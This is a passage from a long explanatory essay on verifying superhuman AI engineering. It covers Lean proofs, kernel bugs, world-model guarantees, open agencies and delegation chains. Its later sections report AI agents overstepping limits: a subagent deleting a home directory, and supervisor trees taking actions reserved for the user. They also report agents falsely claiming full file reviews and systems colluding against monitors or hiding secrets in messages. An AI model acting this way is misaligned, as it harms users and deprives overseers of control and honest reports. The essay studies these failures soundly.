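0.999^29511 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³,

or about one in seven trillion. Errors do not build up like this in Lean, because the kernel rejects a proof with an invalid step. A mistake costs an agent another attempt but does not get into the finished work. The agents' reviews of each other's statements saved time, but the correctness of the theorem did not depend on them. That is why nobody had to read the proof.

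People still had to make sure that the kernel had checked everything. Prove2Me checked each proof separately and assumed the statements it depended on, so "proved" on the platform did not mean that the proofs fitted together. When someone on the team asked whether the theorem was now formalized, an agent replied that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every theorem the next morning and built the whole proof as a single project the day after. That build would have failed if a step had been missing or if the proof had assumed anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted the proof.

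A tool called comparator also confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved was exactly the one in a short reference file. Without this check, a system could in principle have proved an easier theorem under the same name.

The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, but nobody has to trust them. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of them with the original papers. Several cover only special cases or use different definitions, but Asher found no mathematical error. If a special case had been too narrow to support the next step, the kernel would have rejected that step. The differences matter only to someone who wants to use an intermediate theorem for something else.

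An engineer would also want more than correctness. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude said the proof is not readable as mathematics. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. Moving to a newer version of Lean required repairing 19% of the proof files individually. A control system written this way would be very hard to maintain, even if every line were correct.

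### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades, so few doubted that the theorem was true. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no accepted proof when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. People had nothing to compare that work with, so their position was closer to that of an operator with a superhuman engineer.

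*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take 34 years. Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct in one day.

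*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes a check based on four tests that Buzzard had published the week before. The formal statement has to be right, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement, and the proof has to be valid. The statement was already in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several proof-checking kernels written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The kernels worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

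These checks show that the hypothesis is true but do not explain why. Mathematicians will want to know why, and so might an engineer who later has to change a design.

### Does the statement say what people mean?

Both theorems have short statements, but even a short statement can be wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but leaves out the word "positive". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

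Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is fairly good evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A proof that a power plant's design meets its specification would be much weaker evidence that the specification is right, because leaving out a requirement usually makes a specification easier to meet.

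Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but readers could easily assume so from the phrase "checked in Lean".

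Formal work on software tends to need many definitions. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a formal verification company, had Claude Code formalize a paper about programs that do several things at once. Definitions made up more than 60% of the resulting Lean code, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Lean could check the theorems, but only a person could tell whether the definitions matched the paper's meaning. The agent sometimes misunderstood a concept without triggering an error, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on them. Today's agents are much stronger and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but Lean still cannot detect them.

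### Can people trust the checker?

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean wrongly accepted it because it exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a second, unrelated bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that bug could also get past comparator.

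In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that fooling both checkers took two separate bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. When an AI specialized in cybersecurity then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught all of them, which largely answers Paulson's objection. But two checkers protect much less against a system that searches for a pair of bugs than against accidents, and a reward-seeking system that is rewarded for accepted proofs has a reason to search.

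In September the security firm Trail of Bits reported a different fault, in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can work out the value of an expression by logic or by running compiled code, and the two methods gave different answers for one text-handling function. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault was outside the kernel and can affect a proof only if the proof relies on compiled code, in which case Lean lists an extra axiom among its assumptions. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, so this fault did not affect it.

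Lean's developers have since applied proof to the checkers themselves. Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug, so an AI system translated con-leche into Rust, and a second proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A single compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. The proof about con-leche still relies on Lean's older kernel, which checked it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, also warns that the present way of running outside kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries some people are planning.

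Both new kernels accepted the Riemann proof, so the result is very unlikely to be wrong because of a faulty checker. On an engineering project, problems are far more likely to come from the specification than from the checker.

### Programs that come with a proof

Con-leche also shows what AI systems can now do in verified software. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Formal verification used to be slow and costly, and people often assumed that verified programs would run slowly too.

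Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct without human help, as the blog post *who watches the watchers* recounts. The main theorem covers any data smaller than a gigabyte, at every compression level:

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

The theorem establishes that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for every possible file, which no amount of testing could do. But a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged files, files that another program compressed, or memory use. The agents' program also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

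A program whose source code has been proved correct can still fail if the compiler is faulty. In October the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof that doesn't rely on the compiler, because it is about the code the processor runs. It covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program from start to finish. Leip (2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*) believes it is the first published proof of its kind for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. Experts guided the AI models that helped produce it, so the work was less autonomous than the Fermat run. The proof assumes that the formal description of the processor is accurate.

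Amazon's cloud division uses a method that takes less work for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers only the model, and testing is the only link between the model and the program that customers use. Any proof about a physical machine has the same weakness, and its model has to describe steel, weather and people.

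### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm in a given year.

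For a nuclear plant, the world model would include how often the grid fails, how often pumps break and how quickly fuel heats up without cooling. The specification might require the chance of the fuel melting to stay below one in a million a year. A superhuman system would design the plant and prove that the design meets the specification, however difficult the proof was. People would check the proof with a program like Lean's kernel and spend their time examining the world model and the specification.

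Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), object that nobody has an adequate world model for most projects. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a real machine only as far as the symbols match the machine. Dickson's examples include equipment that makes DNA to order. Proving that it will never produce anything harmful would require a model of what every possible sequence could do inside a human body.

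A simple bound shows how much this matters. Let *ε* be the chance of harm that the proof allows according to the model, and let *δ* be the largest difference between the model and reality in the probability of any event. Then

real chance of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in a hundred, the guarantee is good only to about one in a hundred. A better proof barely changes that figure. Nobody can prove what *δ* is, because that would take a complete description of reality.

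The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators, so it met the requirement missing from the earlier power plant order. Its engineers had planned for a tsunami of about six metres. In 2011, one more than twice that height flooded most of the generators, and three reactors melted down. A valid proof based on the engineers' assumptions about waves would not have prevented the accident.

Supporters of the plan reply that a cautious world model can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Designers who don't know how high a tsunami could be can include every height up to 20 metres in the model and require a proof that covers them all. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. But the proof would not cover volcanic ash blocking the generators' air filters if nobody thought to include ash in the model. Wider ranges also rule out more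 designs, and no plant could pass if the model allowed for everything.

Another reply is that the system can compare the model's predictions with its sensor readings and hand control to a simpler backup when the two differ. This suits a machine with a safe state to return to, such as a train that can brake, but is less useful for a half-built dam in a flood. Supporters also expect AI systems to write much better world models than people can. That seems likely, but people would then have to judge a superhuman system's description of the world, which could be as hard as judging the design it proposes.

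Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme to develop the approach in 2024. The best results of 2026 mainly concern the verifier. AI systems can now find proofs millions of lines long, and people can check them in a day. World models have advanced less, except for systems that people built to follow written rules. Zellic and V12 could translate a processor's manual into mathematics because it describes what each instruction does, but there is no such manual for the soil under a power station. Such guarantees are therefore realistic for control software and for machinery that engineers already understand well, but they are a long way off for a whole construction project.

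### What a cheap experiment can settle

When nobody can model a design well, engineers can build it and test it. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins. Designers often want such a protein to bind to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and a laboratory then made and tested the proteins. The tests found signs of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

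A bridge designer who was wrong nine times in ten would be useless, but this success rate is enough when tests are cheap. If it held for a new target, the chance that at least one of 20 designs would bind is

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90.

Nobody has to understand why a design works, or trust the system that produced it. The laboratory only needs to measure binding correctly.

But the experiment settles only whether a protein binds to the virus. The same protein may also bind to healthy tissue, set off an immune reaction, break down within hours or be impossible to make in quantity. Some of these problems can be tested for cheaply, but harm that appears after years of treatment can't, and a developer can't try 20 designs on patients to find it. Choosing the strongest binder could even raise the risk of binding to healthy tissue, because proteins that stick to almost anything tend to do well in a simple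 binding test.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. The American limit on the risk of core damage in a reactor is one in 10,000 a year. To show with 95% confidence that a design meets that limit, from operating experience alone, operators would have to run reactors of that design for about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000.

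Engineers test the parts of a system and calculate the reliability of the whole. About 300 starts without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a pump fails less than once in 100 starts. If a plant has two such pumps and either can cool the reactor alone, both should fail less than once in 10,000 starts. That calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, but a flood can stop both at once, and testing each pump on a dry stand would not reveal this.

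## Does dividing a project among many limited systems keep people in charge?

Eric Drexler has argued since 2015 that by dividing a project among many AI systems, people could get superhuman engineering without having to trust any one of them, much as two fallible pumps can make a reliable cooling system. In his first version of the proposal, each system knows too little to be dangerous. In his second, the systems may know anything, and safety depends on how people divide the work.

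### Designing an aircraft with specialists

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a difficult case. AI systems can already improve other AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and people will use them whatever the risk. He would have one of them rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible while still able to learn whatever people teach it. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) In a simplified form of his notation,

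Improve(*initial AI*, *initial AI*, smallest size that passes the learning tests) → *distilled AI*.

The first system does the rewriting, and the second is the one it rewrites.

Facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest system would leave them out. Drexler compares the result with an infant, who can learn any language but starts with no vocabulary. The system could not work out the missing words by logic, because logic does not determine whether its users speak English or Chinese. Drexler expects the rewriting to remove hidden plans too, since a specific plan for acting in the world has to contain facts about the world.

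People would then teach each copy of this learner one specialty and control what it learns. They could shrink a trained specialist again so that it could no longer learn. They could also restart it from the same saved state for every task, so that it kept nothing from earlier tasks.

One of Drexler's examples is a system that specializes in hypersonic aircraft and has to solve structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems together. In the architecture he outlines for engineering, a customer would first discuss the aircraft with a "chat-and-sketch bot", which turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of required performance. A specification generator converts these into a formal description in physical terms. If a requirement is ambiguous, impossible or inconsistent with another, an explainer translates the problem back for the bot to raise with the customer.

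Design generators then propose aircraft that might meet the description, sometimes starting from earlier designs in a catalogue. Evaluators score the proposals, using a separate simulation service to predict such things as how hot the wings will get. The cycle repeats until a design is good enough to show the customer. A curator adds designs to the catalogue if they are new and perform well. Applied to the aircraft, Drexler's rules would divide knowledge roughly like this:

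| Part | What it knows | What its makers withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | The customer's language and preferences, aircraft terms | Any role in the engineering |
| Specification generator and explainer | How to translate between diagrams and physical descriptions | Any role in the engineering |
| Design generators | Structures, heat, mechanics and airflow | Human language, politics, earth science, memory of past customers |
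| Evaluators and simulator | Physical laws and the performance criteria | The same general knowledge |
| Catalogue and curator | Compact descriptions of successful designs | Everything else about the jobs they came from |

The part with superhuman engineering skill would know almost nothing about people, and the part that talks to people would be unable to design an aircraft. The separation would be imperfect because orders also carry information. From a requirement to fly at a certain height in air of a certain density, a specialist could learn something about the planet. Drexler admits that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from everyday facts. Restarting the specialists between jobs at least stops them from accumulating clues.

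Limiting what each system knows can also hurt the customer. If a customer orders a cheap power plant and leaves out backup cooling, a design generator with no information about power cuts would not add it. The specification generator can flag ambiguous or impossible requirements, but that would not catch a missing one. The bot might have enough general knowledge to raise the issue, but it understands reactors less than the other parts do.

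### From specialists to open agencies

AI did not develop the way Drexler's first version required. The models that now design proteins and write software also contain a great deal of knowledge about politics and persuasion. Drexler had already moved to a broader idea, "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). General intelligence here belongs to a collection of services as a whole, including the service of developing new ones, and agents are just one kind of product. He later acknowledged that language models, which do many jobs in a single system, had weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build, though he did not think they had refuted it.

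In 2023 Drexler described an "open agency", which divides a project among AI systems by role. He stresses that very capable models could fill every role, so the systems do not need to be ignorant. To build a factory or a power station, people would give the goal to several models, which would propose different plans. Other models would compare and criticize the plans, and people would use their advice to choose one. Agents with fixed budgets and deadlines would carry it out in small steps. Separate systems would monitor the results so that people could revise the plan.

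People would discard most proposals, as they already discard most of what language models write. A plan has to exist outside the model that made it, because other systems must be able to carry it out. People can reject a plan if the model explains it badly. Drexler sees nothing wrong with using a single agent for tasks that need quick decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares dividing a large project among many systems to human space programmes, which reach the Moon although nobody involved understands everything.

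The arrangement is supposed to work even if some of its parts are unreliable. Suppose that each critic misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If three critics fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But suppose instead that every critic misses the same 5% of flaws, because they learned from similar data, and that they fail independently on the rest. If each still misses 20% overall, the chance that all three miss a flaw is

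0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054,

which is nearly seven times as high. Adding more critics can never bring it below 5%.

### Dalrymple's version

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft that David Dalrymple posted in 2022 under the name davidad, describes the parts in more detail. It separates planning from acting, and both from learning about the world and about what people want. Dalrymple had a global task in mind, but a power station project could use the same parts.

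Some systems would write a model of how the world works. People would review it much as programmers review each other's code, and a record would show who approved which part and who deferred to whom. Other systems, which Dalrymple calls elicitors, would help people state what they want in terms of that model.

To find gaps, a few of the modelling systems would search for events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. A few of the elicitors would search for outcomes that satisfy everything people have asked for but that people would strongly disapprove of. For the cheap power plant, the elicitors' search might find the design with no backup cooling before anyone approved the order. This is one of the few proposals that include a direct search for missing requirements, although the search depends on the elicitors being able to predict what people would dislike.

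A planner would then find plans that suit different weightings of what the people involved want, and another program would pick a compromise. People would receive a report comparing this plan with carrying on as before, and would decide together whether to go ahead. The system carrying out the plan would work only at a general level, giving detailed work to other systems with narrow tasks and short time limits. It would rely on many separate estimates of the current situation, so that one bad source could not easily mislead it.

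Davidad expected that if any of his assumptions was false, people would discover this before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. One reader found the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. Davidad has since replaced most of the draft with Safeguarded AI, the British research programme on guarantees for AI systems, which he still regards as an open agency architecture.

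### Does one part contain the whole problem?

Soares doubts that dividing the work removes the difficulty. If someone splits a powerful AI into services, he expects that either the parts will lack what makes intelligence powerful and be unable to do anything important, or one part will have enough of it to pose the whole alignment problem.

For the aircraft, that part would be the design generator. Drexler's first version answers Soares by letting the generator reason as well as any mind while keeping it ignorant of the people it would have to outwit. This answer is reasonable for an aircraft's wing but less convincing for a vaccine, which requires detailed knowledge of human bodies, or for managing a building site, which requires knowledge of suppliers, schedules and people. Drexler also concedes that reasoning from ends to means forms a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning,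 so a system that followed his template could still be dangerous.

In an open agency, a planner may be both brilliant and untrustworthy, but it can only make proposals, so it does harm only if people choose a bad one. Safety therefore depends less on the planner's obedience than on how well people check its proposals. Competition among planners does not necessarily help, because it can select for bad proposals that people mistakenly approve, which is the problem that worries Yudkowsky.

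Drexler's 2019 report proposes training advisers differently. Suppose that a sound plan is worth 10 and people would accept it half the time, while a more appealing plan is worth 6 and people would accept it 95% of the time. If developers reward an adviser for what finally happens, the plans earn

0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.95 × 6 = 5.7,

so the adviser does better by offering the appealing plan, and better still by learning to manipulate its client. If developers reward it for how well a plan works when people accept it, it has no reason to care how likely they are to do so, and it offers the sound one. Drexler warns that competition between companies may still favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear. The method also requires somebody to measure how well the plan worked, which could take decades for a reactor.

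A defender of Dalrymple's architecture granted that the planner would contain something close to general intelligence, but said that a formal specification would point it at the right objective. The defender also granted that the plan avoids the problem of building an AI that people could defer to forever. A critic replied that the central problem is the more modest one of building a system that gains enough new understanding for some impressive task without killing anyone. The two disagreed about where that understanding would come from. The defender expected the modelling stage mostly to organize existing science and the planning stage to supply the ingenuity. That seems plausible for a conventional reactor, but less so for Yudkowsky's two strawberries, which would require new biology.

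### Could the parts work together against people?

Dividing the work would achieve little if the planners, critics and monitors colluded. Drexler argued in 2019 that such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt if the systems have different knowledge and abilities, planners compete with one another, critics compete to find flaws, and no system remembers its earlier dealings with the others.

Memory matters because it lets systems exchange favours. Suppose a critic earns 5 points for exposing a bad plan, while keeping quiet earns it a favour worth 1 point in every later review. The critic does better by exposing the plan if it will never meet the planner again, but it does better by keeping quiet if it expects to meet the planner 100 more times.

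Diversity matters because one defector can expose the rest. If 20 critics decide independently whether to report a conspiracy, and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the conspiracy stays secret with probability

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

If all 20 are copies of one model and make the same choice, it stays secret 90% of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the comparison shows why a company that uses its favourite model for every role would lose much of the protection.

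Yudkowsky, who expects capable systems to strike bargains, rejects Drexler's conclusion. One defender of Drexler's approach said that dismissing it would take something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. A critic replied that nobody should expect a formal proof. The critic conceded that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would betray one another, but said that getting anything useful for humanity out of that would be a separate problem. Another researcher found Drexler convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but thought that two systems in a contest, such as debate, would become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable.

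An operator would have to enforce Drexler's conditions rather than assume they hold, since the agents on the German wiki found a shared page to write on, which their developer had not intended.

### Are single agents faster?

Some critics think the safety of open agencies hardly matters, because people will build powerful single agents anyway. A single agent can observe, decide and act faster than an organization in which one system proposes, others criticize and a person chooses. People might therefore need fast agents of their own to defend themselves. Another critic pointed out that someone who wants more money would like an agent that earns it without supervision, which a collection of bounded services does not offer.

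Drexler does not deny that such agents will probably appear, and the 2019 report warns that AI services could make dangerous ones easier to build. But he sees no good reason to prefer them for large projects. Merging planning, management and auditing into one process would make the project harder to inspect, and he considers any gain in simplicity illusory. A commenter who agreed with him added that a system that kept modifying itself would fail ordinary acceptance tests, because the delivered product might differ from the one tested.

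The delay matters much more in short projects than in long ones. Suppose that people must make 100 major choices, one after another, and spend a day on each. That would add less than 5% to the construction time of a power station that takes six years to build, but a software project that agents could finish in 11 days would take about ten times as long. Drexler's approach therefore suits slow, expensive construction better than fast software work, where agents are now most capable.

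### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden one

Drexler warned in 2015 that someone could assemble safe specialists into a system with practically unlimited abilities. Limited agents can also accidentally do together what none of them is allowed to do alone. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that ordinary access controls judge each request without considering earlier ones. On a power station project, one agent might have permission to read confidential drawings and another to write to suppliers. If the first can pass text to the second, the drawings can leave the company even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

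Muruaga's remedy checks each request against everything that has already happened in the session. The checks are fast (99% take at most about a quarter of a millisecond), but they interfere with legitimate work. On a standard set of tests, the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

Such permissions cannot prevent some leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor cannot prevent every leak if it does not check what agents send and how much. For example, if an agent is allowed to write to a supplier, and outsiders can see what the supplier receives, the agent can hide a secret in an ordinary message. *DelegateGuard* therefore recommends combining permissions with checks on content. In engineering work, those checks may require someone who can recognize a reactor secret in a page of pump measurements.

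### Passing authority down a chain

Any large project also needs rules for handing work from one agent to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for this. It treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting a task.

Suppose a company assigns a power station to agent A, which assigns the cooling system to agent B, which assigns the pump controls to agent C. Under a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. "Make the cooling system safe" is too vague to verify, so A and B must keep dividing it until each piece has a definite test, such as whether a pump starts within ten seconds. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could work this way because Lean could check every subgoal. A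 cooling system is harder to verify this way because pumps and valves that pass their own tests may still fail when they operate together.

Each agent should pass on less authority than it has. B may have access to the whole cooling system but should give C access only to the pump controls, and only while C needs it. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions that an agent can pass on. B might be competent to order valves but not to judge whether another agent should order them, in which case it would need an outside checker's approval to pass on that permission. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and those of every agent below it.

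Responsibility passes back up the chain. A answers to the company for everything A delegated, and B answers to A for C's work. A can't watch C directly, so B inspects C's work and sends A a signed report. A then has to check B's own work and whether B checked C properly. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. An AI agent has no money of its own, so in practice a company would have to cover its liability. Compensation also does little to repair the harm from a reactor accident, so stopping to ask is the better choice for irreversible steps.

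People still need to be able to use the authority they keep. If requests for approval come too often, supervisors will approve them out of habit. Tomašev and colleagues would let routine work continue and require more thought, such as a written justification, when something is uncertain or important. They also warn against putting someone in the chain only to take the blame for decisions they cannot influence. They suggest occasionally giving engineers tasks that an AI system could do more cheaply, so that the engineers remain able to judge the work.

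*Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other limits an operator could set. Permission might expire on a set date, apply only under certain conditions, pass through at most a fixed number of agents, or require approval from, say, two of three engineers. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, uses the simplest limit on depth by letting only its main agent delegate. The main agent doesn't see how its subagents work, so they must cite sources for what they report.

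*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that recent proposals agree on the basic rules, which are to record the chain of delegation, narrow authority at each step, tie it to a particular task and leave evidence for auditors. But it describes this agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports that the security tools for such rules are mature, but that agent frameworks neither combine them nor provide them for delegation between agents that cannot trust each other.

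### What happens when agents delegate

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request never authorized. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount the incident in *MasDrift* and test how often delegation goes wrong like this when nobody is attacking the system.

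Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines work for the agents with actions reserved for the user. For example, an agent might have to check supplier invoices and prepare a batch of payments, but not issue any payment until the user approves. The agents have the tools to do the work and to take the reserved actions. The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, to groups of equal peers, and to trees in which supervisors divide the work and only the agents at the bottom use the tools. The table shows averages over five models.

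| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks with a reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Group of peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Supervisors helped agents finish more work, but made them much more likely to overstep. Adding a third level raised task completion by half a percentage point and violations by eight points. Groups of eight peers rarely took reserved actions, so the number of agents was not the cause. The top supervisor dropped more than 70% of the lost limits when it restated the task at the first handoff. Deeper hierarchies did not lose limits more often, but they gave the agents below more chances to act once a limit was lost.

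Reserved actions were especially common when a strong model directed cheaper ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in the supervisor trees, it took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. It often failed to pass on the user's limits, but the Sol agents at the bottom usually avoided reserved actions anyway. With Sol in charge and the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano at the bottom, the rate was 24.9%. Nano in every role averaged about 9%, so testing each model alone would not have revealed the higher rate when they were combined.

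Xu and colleagues then compared two ways to enforce the limits. In both, a separate AI system reads the user's request and writes a rule for every tool. When an agent tries to use a tool, a monitor scores the action twice. The scope score is 0 if the action fits what the rule covers, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it does not fit. The timing score is 0 if the tool is available now, 1 if it needs approval first and 2 if it is forbidden. The verdict is

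max(scope score, timing score),

where 0 means allow, 1 means ask the user and 2 means refuse. Issuing a supplier's payment before approval would score 0 for scope and 1 for timing, so the monitor would ask.

The first method keeps the original rules outside the chain and applies them to every action. It reduced violations for every model without eliminating them, blocked at most 3.5% of the required actions, and changed completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. In the second method, each agent passes the rules to the next and may narrow what they allow but never widen it. This stopped every violation, but also blocked up to 54.5% of required actions and cut completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors restricted the agents below them too much because they could not foresee what those agents would need.

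This is a problem for proposals that rely on each agent to narrow authority for the next, as Tomašev and colleagues' framework does. Narrowing does keep a chain safe, but its drawbacks would tempt operators to switch it off. Checking every important action against the original order seems more practical. However, a large project would need many updates to that order, and the tests used fixed limits that users had stated clearly. The monitor also treated every request for approval as granted, so the first method's results do not show what a careful person would have stopped. The tests left out coding and set every task in a simulated office, so the percentages may not apply to a construction project.

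Supervisors may not improve the work either. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write reports about 43 laptops. Each team wrote one report with a manager that could order up to two revisions and one with a manager that could only comment. Teams used 51.5% more tokens when the manager could order revisions, and a panel of AI judges rated their reports slightly less useful and less clear. First drafts were about equally good, but revised reports contained many more words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps only when the manager can verify the work. Their data support the claim that authority doesn't help when the manager can't verify the work, but don't show that it helps when the manager can, because nearly all the checkable facts were right under both arrangements.

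A chain of signed reports also depends on agents describing their work honestly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

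In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to use subagents or forbade it. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 sometimes passes on subagents' claims without checking them. A signature would show that B had sent a report about C's pump controls, but not that B had looked at the controls. The record of which files an agent opened exposed the false claims in these tests, and a company could keep similar records for design work. To check a weld or a foundation, it would need sensors or an inspector that did not rely on the agent's account.
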